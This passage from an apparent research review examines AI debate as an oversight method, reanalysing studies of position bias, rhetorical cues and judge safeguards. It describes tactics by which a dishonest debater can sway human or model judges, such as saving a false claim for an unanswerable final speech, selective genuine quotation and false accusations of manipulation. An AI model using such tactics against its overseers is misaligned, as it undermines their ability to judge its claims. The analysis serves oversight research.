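This advantage may not come from speaking second, because the opening debater also chose which position to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own beliefs. In one example, a model that put duty above revenge read that the judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. Models often abandoned their own position to suit the described judge, leaving that position to the opponent. But the actual judge had no such personality.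 It was instructed to be objective and, as a language model, may have shared many of the debaters' original beliefs. Openers could therefore have chosen the weaker position.

By a rough calculation, the opener's choice of position could explain a 6-point advantage for the second debater. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, the judge chose the same position 86% of the time on average, regardless of who defended it. If the opener picked the position the judge liked less in 58% of debates, the second debater would win 86% of those and 14% of the rest, or 56% in total, with no effect from speaking order. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign positions so that each one opened half of the debates.

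Most earlier debate experiments avoided the problem by using simultaneous speeches. When Carro and colleagues did the same, the overall ranking of the debaters changed little, but GPT-4o did better and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. According to ratings calculated from all their results, GPT-4o would beat Gemini 49% of the time in sequential debates and 58% in simultaneous ones. Gemini may have been better at using what it had just read, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance or the chosen positions.

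The model judges in de Wynter and Yuan's study also tended to favor the second speaker, but that speaker was always a language model, while the first was usually a person.

### Did the first speaker really win in the detective debates?

The human judges in Liu and colleagues' study seemed to have the opposite preference, favoring the side that spoke first. Each of the 369 judges read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the culprit's accuser spoke second, a gap of 21.5 points (confidence interval 11.6 to 31.5). Among the 72 judges whose debate had no planted cue, the gap was 42.5 points (75% against 32%).

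The first speaker won about 61% of all verdicts, a verdict shift of 11 points, compared with 3 points or less for the language models of 2026. When a debater used a planted cue, judges sided with that debater 67% of the time if the debater spoke first and 50% if second. This difference is not separate evidence, because it reflects the same preference for the first speaker in the same debates.

Liu and colleagues write that they balanced speaking order and could therefore estimate its effect without confounding. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, but the order within each story never changed, so any difference between the two pairs of stories would look like an effect of order. The table shows three measures of how hard each story was. The readers' votes come from the website that published the stories, and the percentage is the culprit's share of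 the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate. The human judges' accuracy covers the 242 judges who explained their choice. The last column covers the debates without a planted cue.

| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Readers' votes for the culprit | Human judges who were right | Model judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% | 3 of 6 |
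| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% | 5 of 6 |

The reported significance (p < 0.001) was calculated as if the 369 judges were independent tests of speaking order, but there were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of them. If order made no difference and Liu and colleagues had chosen those two stories at random, they would have picked the two easiest one time in six, so a difference like this could easily arise by chance.

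The readers' votes are some evidence that the stories do not explain the whole gap. Readers of the full text found the two pairs about equally easy, casting an average of 68% of their votes for the culprit when the accuser would speak first and 72% when the accuser would speak second. But the debate judges did better than the readers on the necklace story, where the accuser spoke first, and much worse on the leprechaun story, where the accuser spoke second.

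But a story that is easy to solve when read in full may be hard to judge from a debate, which presents only selected facts. The judges' explanations suggest that the stories differed in this way. Of the 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 53 had read one of the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. In the necklace story, for example, the culprit wore pointed heels that leave marks in a carpet. In the briefcase story, judges instead had to choose between two railway porters by their age and manner.

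The six model judges that Liu and colleagues used to check their debates showed the reverse pattern. On the debates without a planted cue, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 of 12 when the accuser spoke second. If the debates where the accuser spoke second were simply harder, the models should have done worse on them too. However, a preference for the last speaker would also produce this pattern, and the models chose the last speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. Human judges chose the first speaker in 51 of 72 verdicts on the same four debates. People and models therefore responded differently, but these results don't show whether order or content caused the difference.

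The first speaker could plausibly have had a real advantage, because the opening speech was the judge's first account of the case. This might have been easy to test. Liu and colleagues had each model write its main argument independently and reply to a fixed summary of the opponent's claim, not to the opponent's actual words, so they could probably have shown half of the judges the same speeches in the opposite order.

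This design also helps explain why the result differs from that of Carro and colleagues. In the detective debates, the second speaker had the last word but no extra knowledge of what the opponent had said, whereas the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates had both. The experiments also differed in their judges and in whether the questions had right answers, so their results don't contradict each other, and neither experiment isolates the effect of order.

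### What averaging over both orders removes

A simple remedy for position bias when a judge compares two finished answers is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities. Suppose the judge leans toward answer X by l because of its content, in log-odds, and whichever answer comes first gains c. The judge's leaning toward X is then l + c when X comes first and l − c when it comes second. If l is 0.2 and c is 0.5, the judge gives X a probability of 67% in first place and 43% in second, so the two verdicts conflict. The average is 55%, so X wins, as it would have without the bias.

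Averaging over the two orders works for any value of c. The average is above 50% if the judge is more likely to pick X when X comes first than to pick the other answer when that one comes first. These probabilities come from leanings of l + c and −l + c, so X wins exactly when l is positive. The order of the answers no longer affects the verdict, but their content and the judge's other biases still do.

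Averaging a judge's results over both answer orders requires probabilities, which typed decision models supply. For judges that return only a verdict, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and otherwise called a tie. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities of their typed models, which doubled the computation and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. The gain may be small partly because order mostly changes close verdicts, which judges often get wrong anyway.

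The same remedy works for simultaneous speeches, and Carro and colleagues used it. In a sequential debate, swapping the texts would put a reply before the speech it answers. Even if the judge could follow this, the second speaker would keep the benefit of having heard the opponent, because that benefit is in the words of the reply. Suppose debater Y speaks second and its reply moves the judge's leaning toward Y by h. The leaning toward X is then l − h + c in one reading order and l − h − c in the other. Averaging removes the order effect c but leaves l − h. If l is 0.2 and h is 0.4, Y wins even though the judge would have chosen X had neither debater heard the other.

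Researchers can instead run the debate again with Y speaking first, as Irving and colleagues proposed. This produces new speeches, and the advantage of speaking second cancels out only if it is equal for both debaters. Suppose X defends the truth and gains 0.2 by speaking second, while Y gains 0.8 because it can save a false claim for the final speech, which nobody can answer. With l still 0.2, the leaning toward X is 0.4 when X speaks second and −0.6 when Y does. The average is −0.1, so the wrong answer wins overall.

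If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as debate's supporters hope, hearing the opponent first should help an honest debater more than a dishonest one, and removing this advantage would make the judge less accurate. To test this, researchers would have to run sequential debates on questions with known answers and vary separately who is honest and who speaks last.

Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage of speaking order within each round, but neither debater can answer the other's final speech, so a dishonest debater can still save a false claim for the end. Liu and colleagues' rules banned new evidence in the rebuttals, which would limit this tactic if someone enforced the ban.

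## Do expertise, access to the source and time protect a judge?

The persuasion theories predict that a cue loses force when the judge takes in more of the evidence, and knowing the subject, seeing the source or having time to read can help a judge do that. Testing this prediction requires varying both the cue and the judge's situation in the same experiment, as Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman did with the author's credentials and the students' stake in the exam.

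Debate researchers have mostly varied only the judge's situation and measured accuracy. A judge whose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% may still move 10 points toward whichever side sounds more certain, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the judge resists presentation cues.

### Professional judges

Trial judges weigh opposing arguments for a living. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, gave Florida trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, but most people answer ten. Of the 252 judges who answered all three puzzles, 28% got this one right and 69% answered ten cents. They averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, between students at Harvard (1.43) and Michigan (1.18), and judges with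 more years on the bench did no better.

Judges who gave the wrong answer, ten cents, guessed on average that 91% of their colleagues would solve the puzzle, while those who got it right guessed 65%. A judge who makes this mistake may therefore see no need to check the answer. But the puzzles measure whether people question their first answer, not how they react to a cue, and Guthrie and colleagues accept that judges take more care in court.

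Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, review experiments that measure how irrelevant information affects judges. In one, municipal judges fined a hypothetical nightclub three times as much when it was called Club 11,866 as when it was called Club 58. In another, judges compared a well-qualified psychiatrist with a well-qualified psychologist. Adding a poorly qualified psychiatrist made the good one seem more credible, although the newcomer's credentials had no bearing on either expert's. Rachlinski and Wistrich caution that researchers tend to look for judges' failings, and that nobody can estimate how many real cases such influences distort. The experiments show that judges are open to irrelevant influences despite their legal training, but few show whether judges are less susceptible than laypeople.

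Trial judges are experts in judging but often know little about the psychiatry or engineering in a case. Knowledge of the subject may protect people better. In Weisberg's experiment, irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, though it included only 48 experts. This result is of limited use for debate, which is meant for questions that the judge knows too little to answer alone.

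There is little evidence on whether expertise helps people judge AI debates. Nearly all 19 participants in the study by Michael and colleagues had some experience of debating or research. The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged in total, but some of this is probably luck. Someone who is right 84% of the time will get 18 out of 18 about 4% of the time, and 8 out of 8 about 25% of the time. Liu and colleagues asked judges to report their own debate experience, but with only 369 verdicts spread over four planted cues, any comparison between experienced and inexperienced judges would be very uncertain.

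A judge's existing beliefs may also affect how accurately they judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate or a consultancy with a single persuasive adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, but consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%, so their beliefs did not protect them from the adviser. The experiment did not vary any presentation cue.

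### Stronger model judges

If knowledge protects a judge, stronger language models should respond less to cues. Tests by Lukassen and colleagues support this for speaking order, but the same 2026 models' reactions to invented citations and emotional tone were stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo's and in the opposite direction.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, compared 23 model judges with people on 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and six automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters agreed poorly with these ratings. Larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. Asking the larger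 models to reason first usually helped a little but made some of the smaller ones worse.

The larger models also gave lower scores than people did, mainly to speeches written by machines. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below people's scores. Sternlicht and colleagues say the GPT-2 speeches may flow better than those assembled from separate human arguments but contain weaker arguments. People may therefore have given more credit for flow than the models did. But the speeches differed in many ways besides fluency, and Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches.

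Agreement with people is also an uncertain sign of good judgment here. The speeches argue about policy, so there is no correct rating, and a model that shared people's weakness for polished prose would agree with them more. The judges also read single speeches with no opponent. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, the strongest model judges scored new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. This result doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 had better arguments or a style that model judges like.

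### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Michael and colleagues ran debates about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and software verified the debaters' quotations. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and the researchers kept only those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Each debate set the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one. The judges could rarely guess the answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

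The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the judge could ask questions after each round.

The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who is 80% sure of the correct answer scores −0.32, and another round improves the score only if it raises that probability above about 83%. The rule rewards judges for reporting their true probabilities and discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have seen the whole story.

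Human participants played all the roles in some sessions, and GPT-4 replaced the debaters or consultants in others. The judges were always people.

| Setting | Verdicts | Accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Michael and colleagues found that debate between people was 10 points more accurate than consultancy, though the evidence for the difference is moderate (p = 0.04). They added consultancy several months after the debates began, when the mix of participants had changed, which could explain some of the gap. They estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or mislabeled.

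Verified quotations alone did not protect the judges. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), yet the dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. They could mislead with genuine quotations by leaving out passages that contradicted their case. In a debate, the opponent can quote those passages.

GPT-4's results are different because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Over a third of its quotations in debates were also ones it had already used. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how judges would do against a current model.

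### Why the judges erred

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the reasons. The published percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. The table lists the most common reasons and the two that concern presentation. A verdict can have several reasons.

| Reason for the wrong verdict | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
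|---|---|---|
| The honest side left out important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| The dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| The judge relied on superficial behavior | 3 | 2 |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 2 | 2 |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 0 | 13 |

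By this count, presentation contributed to at most 5 of the 24 wrong verdicts, or about 3% of all 154 debates. This is some evidence that style matters less than evidence and attention when debaters quote a verified source. But the researchers did not vary style, and they examined only wrong verdicts, so they would have missed debates in which style pushed the judge toward the right answer. Style may also have contributed to other errors, since a judge may overlook a clear argument because the other side sounded better.

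### Ninety seconds with the source

Reading the source could protect judges better than reading quotations chosen by debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story of about 5,000 words. One group saw only the story, and another also saw short extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer. A third saw the story, the extracts and a written argument of up to 500 characters for each answer.

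On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the extracts and 72% with the extracts and the arguments, so adding the arguments did not improve accuracy. Neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, so workers had to find any flaws on their own. About a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

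Parrish and colleagues also found that workers chose an argument's answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every 10 extra words in the argument, and 4.2 points more often for every extra extract. These estimates compare workers who saw the arguments with workers who saw only the story, which removes the effect of one answer being more plausible from the start. A longer argument may still contain a better reason, but arguments for the right answer were not longer on average than arguments for the wrong one, so a preference for length would not have made workers more accurate.

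The effect of extra extracts suggests that verified quotations can act as a cue too, since workers may have counted them instead of reading them. Opposing arguments can also use the same genuine quotation. In one published example, the question is what an alien ship mainly cares about. Both arguments quote the ship's plea that its masters "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. One argument concludes that the ship wants to deliver the passengers unharmed, and the other that its masters are bounty hunters. Verification shows that the words are in the story, but the judge still has to decide what they imply.

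In pilot tests, workers did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Most workers finished early, so this does not show that time is unimportant. The median worker who saw the arguments took 57 seconds, and even two minutes is short for a 5,000-word story.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) addressed some of these problems. Ten professional writers wrote a reply to each argument, and 16 judges, the best half of a larger group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, judges who saw the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only the story and extracts. When the penalty was larger, the two groups had similar error rates (13.3% and 13.7%). Higher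 stakes may therefore reduce the harm from misleading arguments, as the persuasion theories predict, but none of the differences between judges with and without arguments were statistically significant.

Michael's debates probably did better than Parrish's partly because Michael's judges could not see the story and got nearly all their evidence from the debaters, while Parrish's judges could look for evidence themselves. Michael's judges could also question experienced debaters over several rounds, which may explain some of the difference. Other debate studies have also found larger accuracy gains when the judge lacked the source, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), than when the judge could see everything, as in most of the tasks of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. Access to the source may therefore improve a judge's verdicts while reducing the gain from debate.

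### Checking the critic

A judge that can check an argument may not do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with model judges that could see the whole problem and a proposed answer. One model, the proposer, solved the problem and defended its solution. In debate, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Consultancy had no critic. Neither setup required a model to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

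The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from colored grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. They also reviewed samples of the judges' written verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

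| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

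Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate lowered these judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without testing it. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.

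A judge's ability to solve the problem alone did not predict how much it gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but gained 14 points as a judge, probably because checking a proposed rule against the examples is easier than finding it. The model gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems but gained almost nothing from debate.

Adding a critic made gpt-oss-20B check much less, much as people in Sah and colleagues' study bought less feedback when an adviser sounded sure. Checking less did not make gpt-oss-20B noticeably worse, perhaps because its critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did alone.

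Elasky and colleagues can't separate the two conditions, because both held in three of their five pairings and both failed in the other two. The successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics, but a judge that copied its critic would also match it. The claim that these judges checked the arguments therefore depends on the review of their written verdicts.

More argument did not lead to better verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one turn and two. Michael's human judges, by contrast, made several of their errors by stopping after one round. An extra round may help more when the debaters still have hidden evidence to reveal. The 2024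 paper also found that judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, on both easy questions (82.5% against 73.5%) and hard ones (65.7% against 56.7%).

None of these experiments varied the style of a critic's speech. A judge that summarizes arguments without testing them seems likely to be more sensitive to how they sound, but this is a prediction.

### Crossing a cue with a safeguard

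A direct test would add a cue, such as more certain wording, to the correct side of some debates and to the wrong side of others. A random half of the judges could open the source, and the other half could read only the debaters' quotations. The experimenter would then compare how far the cue shifted verdicts in each half. Recording who opened the source would show whether access led to checking, though judges who choose to check may differ from those who don't. The same design could test a time limit. Experimenters can't assign expertise at random, but they could teach some judges the subject beforehand.

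This experiment needs many more verdicts than one that only tests whether a cue shifts verdicts. Suppose a cue shifts verdicts by 10 points when judges can't open the source and by 5 when they can. If verdicts are fairly evenly split, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 3,100 independent verdicts. About 780 would be enough if access removed the shift completely. Studies with a few hundred human judges are therefore too small to show that a safeguard halves a cue's effect.

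A cue may shift judges with the source less because they discount it, or only because they have stronger evidence against it. The same change in log-odds moves a confident judge's probability less than an undecided judge's, so the experimenter should compare shifts in log-odds as well as in probability.

Model judges would make the test much cheaper. A researcher could take the critics' speeches from Elasky and colleagues' experiment and make some more assertive while leaving each counterexample unchanged. If checking protects a judge, Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts should shift less than gpt-oss-20B's on the same speeches. Comparing gpt-oss-20B with and without a prompt to test every counterexample before its verdict would then show whether checking itself reduces the shift, since the judge would otherwise be the same.

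## What happened when one side of a debate was given these features?

Most of the experiments so far either added a cue to a standalone answer or ran debates without changing their style. Liu and colleagues added a cue to one side of a complete debate with a known right answer, then asked people for a verdict. This is the most direct evidence on whether presentation can decide a debate, although the opposing debater had no chance to respond to the cue.

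### Four stories and 68 debates

These are the same debates in which human judges seemed to favor the first speaker. Each debate is about a short mystery with a published solution. One language model accuses the culprit, and another accuses the innocent character whom readers had suspected most. Neither model may invent facts.

Each debate has six speeches. Both sides first retell the story without arguing, choosing facts that suit them. Each side then accuses its suspect, and finally defends the suspect the other side accused.

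Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate per story. They then made altered versions in which one side used one of four techniques in its accusation and rebuttal:

- A verbose debater gave a second reason for its accusation and another for its defense. This lengthened the accusation from three sentences to five and the rebuttal from five to seven.
- An anchoring debater picked one point from its opening speech and kept asking whether the other side's evidence outweighed it.
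- A jargon debater put ordinary facts into legal or technical terms, as if a delay were a "downstream scheduling variance".
- A fallacious debater relied on one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as judging a man's whole character from a single outburst.

Each technique appeared on either side and in two variants, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 judges through Prolific, a recruitment website. They paid each judge $4.50, plus $0.50 for picking the side that accused the real culprit. They dropped 31 judges, 29 for reading implausibly fast. Of the remaining 369, 72 read a plain debate and 297 read an altered one. None saw the original story. The researchers waited until each judge had given a verdict before asking whether either side had seemed biased.

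### A shift of 8.6 points

Let X be 1 if side A carries the cue, −1 if side B does, and 0 in a plain debate. Liu and colleagues fitted the model

logit P(A) = a + bX

where the logit is the log-odds, a is the judges' general leaning toward side A, and b is the push from the cue. If σ turns log-odds back into a probability, the verdict shift is

shift = ½ [σ(a + b) − σ(a − b)]

The estimates were a = 0.448 and b = 0.366. With these values, the model predicts that judges pick side A 69.3% of the time when side A carries the cue and 52.0% of the time when side B carries it. Half of the difference is 8.6 points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), so judges picked the side with the cue about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

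The plain debates do not fit the model well. Judges picked side A in 70.8% of them, compared with 66.9% when A had the cue and 49.7% when B did. The cue seems to have helped only side B, which always spoke second. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a mismatch this large about 6% of the time, so it may be due to chance. The mismatch matters little for the main estimate, because half the difference between 66.9% and 49.7% is also 8.6 points.

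The separate estimates for the four techniques are much less certain.

| Technique | Judges | Verdict shift (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four effects point in the same direction, but none is statistically significant on its own. The differences between them are well within what chance could produce (p = 0.96), so the table's ranking doesn't show which technique works best. An experiment would need roughly 250 judges per technique to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points.

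The pooled interval is also slightly too narrow, because it treats the judges as independent when about five of them read each altered debate. If judges who read the same debate agree slightly (a correlation of 0.1), the interval widens to roughly 2 to 15 points. That range still excludes zero, but the pooled shift comes from only four stories and may not hold for other kinds of question.

### Judges who noticed, and judges who were sure

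Few judges recognized how a debate had been altered. About 55% of those who read an altered debate reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Of the 297, 88 (30%) named the side that carried the cue, and 33 (11%) also recognized the technique. Judges recognized verbosity most often, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other techniques.

The 88 judges who correctly named the side with the cue as biased voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing a bias may lead judges to discount the argument. But the judges answered the question about bias after voting, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. Either could explain why 37% of the judges who voted against the side with the cue named it as biased, compared with 24% of those who voted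 for it.

Other results give little evidence that awareness protects judges. Judges who said they knew the technique were just as likely as other judges to side with the debater who used it. Those who correctly reported some bias, whether or not they named the side, voted for the side with the cue slightly more often than other judges (63% versus 53%), though this could be chance.

The judges' confidence didn't indicate whether they were right, either. The 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, hardly worse than the others, who were right about half the time. The odds that a judge had followed the cue rose by 19% with each point of confidence, but the interval runs from 0% to 42%. Accepting confident human verdicts and sending only hesitant ones to a second judge would therefore have caught few of these errors.

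Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. However, almost all of these judges had read one of two stories, and the advantage appeared in only one of them:

| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Gave another reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 85% right (29 of 34) | 25% right (4 of 16) |
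| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 63% right (12 of 19) | 76% right (31 of 41) |

In the necklace story, the culprit's heel marks are the key to the solution, so judges who mentioned physical evidence had mostly found the right clue. In the quarterback story, judges who mentioned physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from the cue. Those who relied on it sided with the debater who had the cue 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdict in altered debates.

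### What the 8.6 points measure

Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can change verdicts when the evidence stays the same. Their design supports a weaker claim, because the altered debates differed from the plain ones in more than presentation.

The extra reason in the verbose version seems to have persuaded at least one judge, who favored a verbose accuser in the necklace story, explaining that the suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. The pockets belong to the second reason the researchers had prepared for accusing him, so the verbose version probably added them.

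Anchoring and the fallacies also changed more than the wording, so of the four techniques, only jargon clearly meets the definition of a presentation feature. The estimated effect of jargon, 7.2 points, comes from 75 judges and is compatible with no effect. If some of the persuasion came from the extra reasons and faulty inferences, the pooled figure overstates the effect of style.

The researchers also screened the altered debates by showing each one to six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the side with the cue, relative to its verdict on the plain debate, and none moved away. They regenerated the debates that failed. This rule guarantees a verdict shift of at least 17 points among those six models, and their published verdicts show a shift of 25 points. The shift among human judges was about a third of those 25 points.

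A rewrite with no cue could also pass this test. Suppose each model changes its verdict by chance on 10% of rewrites, half the time in each direction. The chance that no model moves away is 0.95⁶, or 74%, and the chance that no model moves in either direction is 0.90⁶, or 53%. The difference means that about 20% of rewrites without a cue would pass, so repeated attempts would soon produce one.

If these changes are just noise in the models, debates that pass by luck should not affect people, and including them makes the human shift smaller. But if some rewrites pass because they are better argued, people may prefer them too, and the shift would reflect better writing instead of the cue. The experiment needed a control in which one side's speeches went through the same rewriting and selection with no technique added. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 8.6 points any rewrite would have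 produced.

Selection is less of a problem for estimating what a trained debater could achieve, since training also selects for whatever wins. The estimate may be too low for that purpose, because the debaters used one technique at a time, followed fixed instructions and did not adapt to the judge. A system trained over many thousands of debates would not have these limits.

The difficulty of the questions probably raised the estimate. Judges were right about half the time even in plain debates, so the evidence they took in gave them little reason to resist a cue. In the model, an effect of b = 0.366 shifts an evenly divided judge by about 9 percentage points, and a judge who would otherwise pick one side 80% of the time by about 6. Shifts should therefore be smaller in debates that inform judges better, even if the cue is equally strong.

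### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one language model explain the correct answer to a question neutrally and another defend a false answer forcefully and emotionally. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. Neither side could reply to the other. A third model from the same family read both arguments in random order, chose one answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

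They call the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer the persuasion override rate. A second version weights each verdict by the judge's confidence c:

weighted rate = (sum of c over wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts)

Suppose a judge is wrong on two questions out of five, with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, and right on three, with confidence 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The plain rate is 40%, but the weighted rate is 1.7/3.4, or 50%, because the judge's confidence is higher when it is wrong. Agarwal and Khanna calculate c by multiplying the judge's rating, as a fraction of 5, by the probability the model assigns to its verdict. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.736.

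Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, giving both sides the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest at about 90 to 120 words. Beyond that, Mistral 7B was misled more as the answers grew longer, while Phi-4 14B remained comparatively steady. They suggest that very short answers leave out detail a judge needs, while very long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

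They conclude that rhetorical style can sway a judge toward a wrong answer, but the override rate can't establish this because it counts every wrong verdict, whatever the cause. A small model may already believe a popular myth, and would then pick the false answer even if the false side wrote plainly. The experiment has no condition in which the false side also writes neutrally. If a judge were wrong on 35% of questions when the false side wrote forcefully and 30% when it wrote neutrally, the override rate would be 35%, though style would account for only 5 points.

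The result may not carry over to current models either. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 heavily penalized emotional wording, so the same forceful style might now help the truthful side.

### Can an opponent answer a cue?

Debate's main defense against misleading rhetoric is that the other side can object to it. Liu and colleagues did not test this defense, because they altered one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore never mentioned the jargon, exposed the fallacy or answered the extra reason. The 8.6 points are an estimate of the effect of an unanswered cue, and a live opponent might reduce that effect.

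Judges who named the side with the cue voted for it less often. If recognizing the cue made them discount it, an opponent whose objection made every judge recognize it might lower that side's share of the vote from 59% to 48%, which would more than remove its advantage. If they named that side because they had already rejected it, the objection might have no effect.

A dishonest debater can also accuse its opponent of manipulation. Many people might believe the false accusation, since nearly half of the judges of plain debates reported bias where the researchers had planted none. An objection is more useful if the judge can check it, as judges could with the counterexamples that helped them reject wrong programs in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

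A factual rebuttal may not be enough. In the necklace story, the colonel could not have used his large pockets, because his coat was hanging in a closet. The researchers had prepared this as his main defense, so the judges probably read it. Yet of the 13 judges in that story who relied mainly on opportunity, only 2 were right, and many of the other 11 mentioned the pockets.

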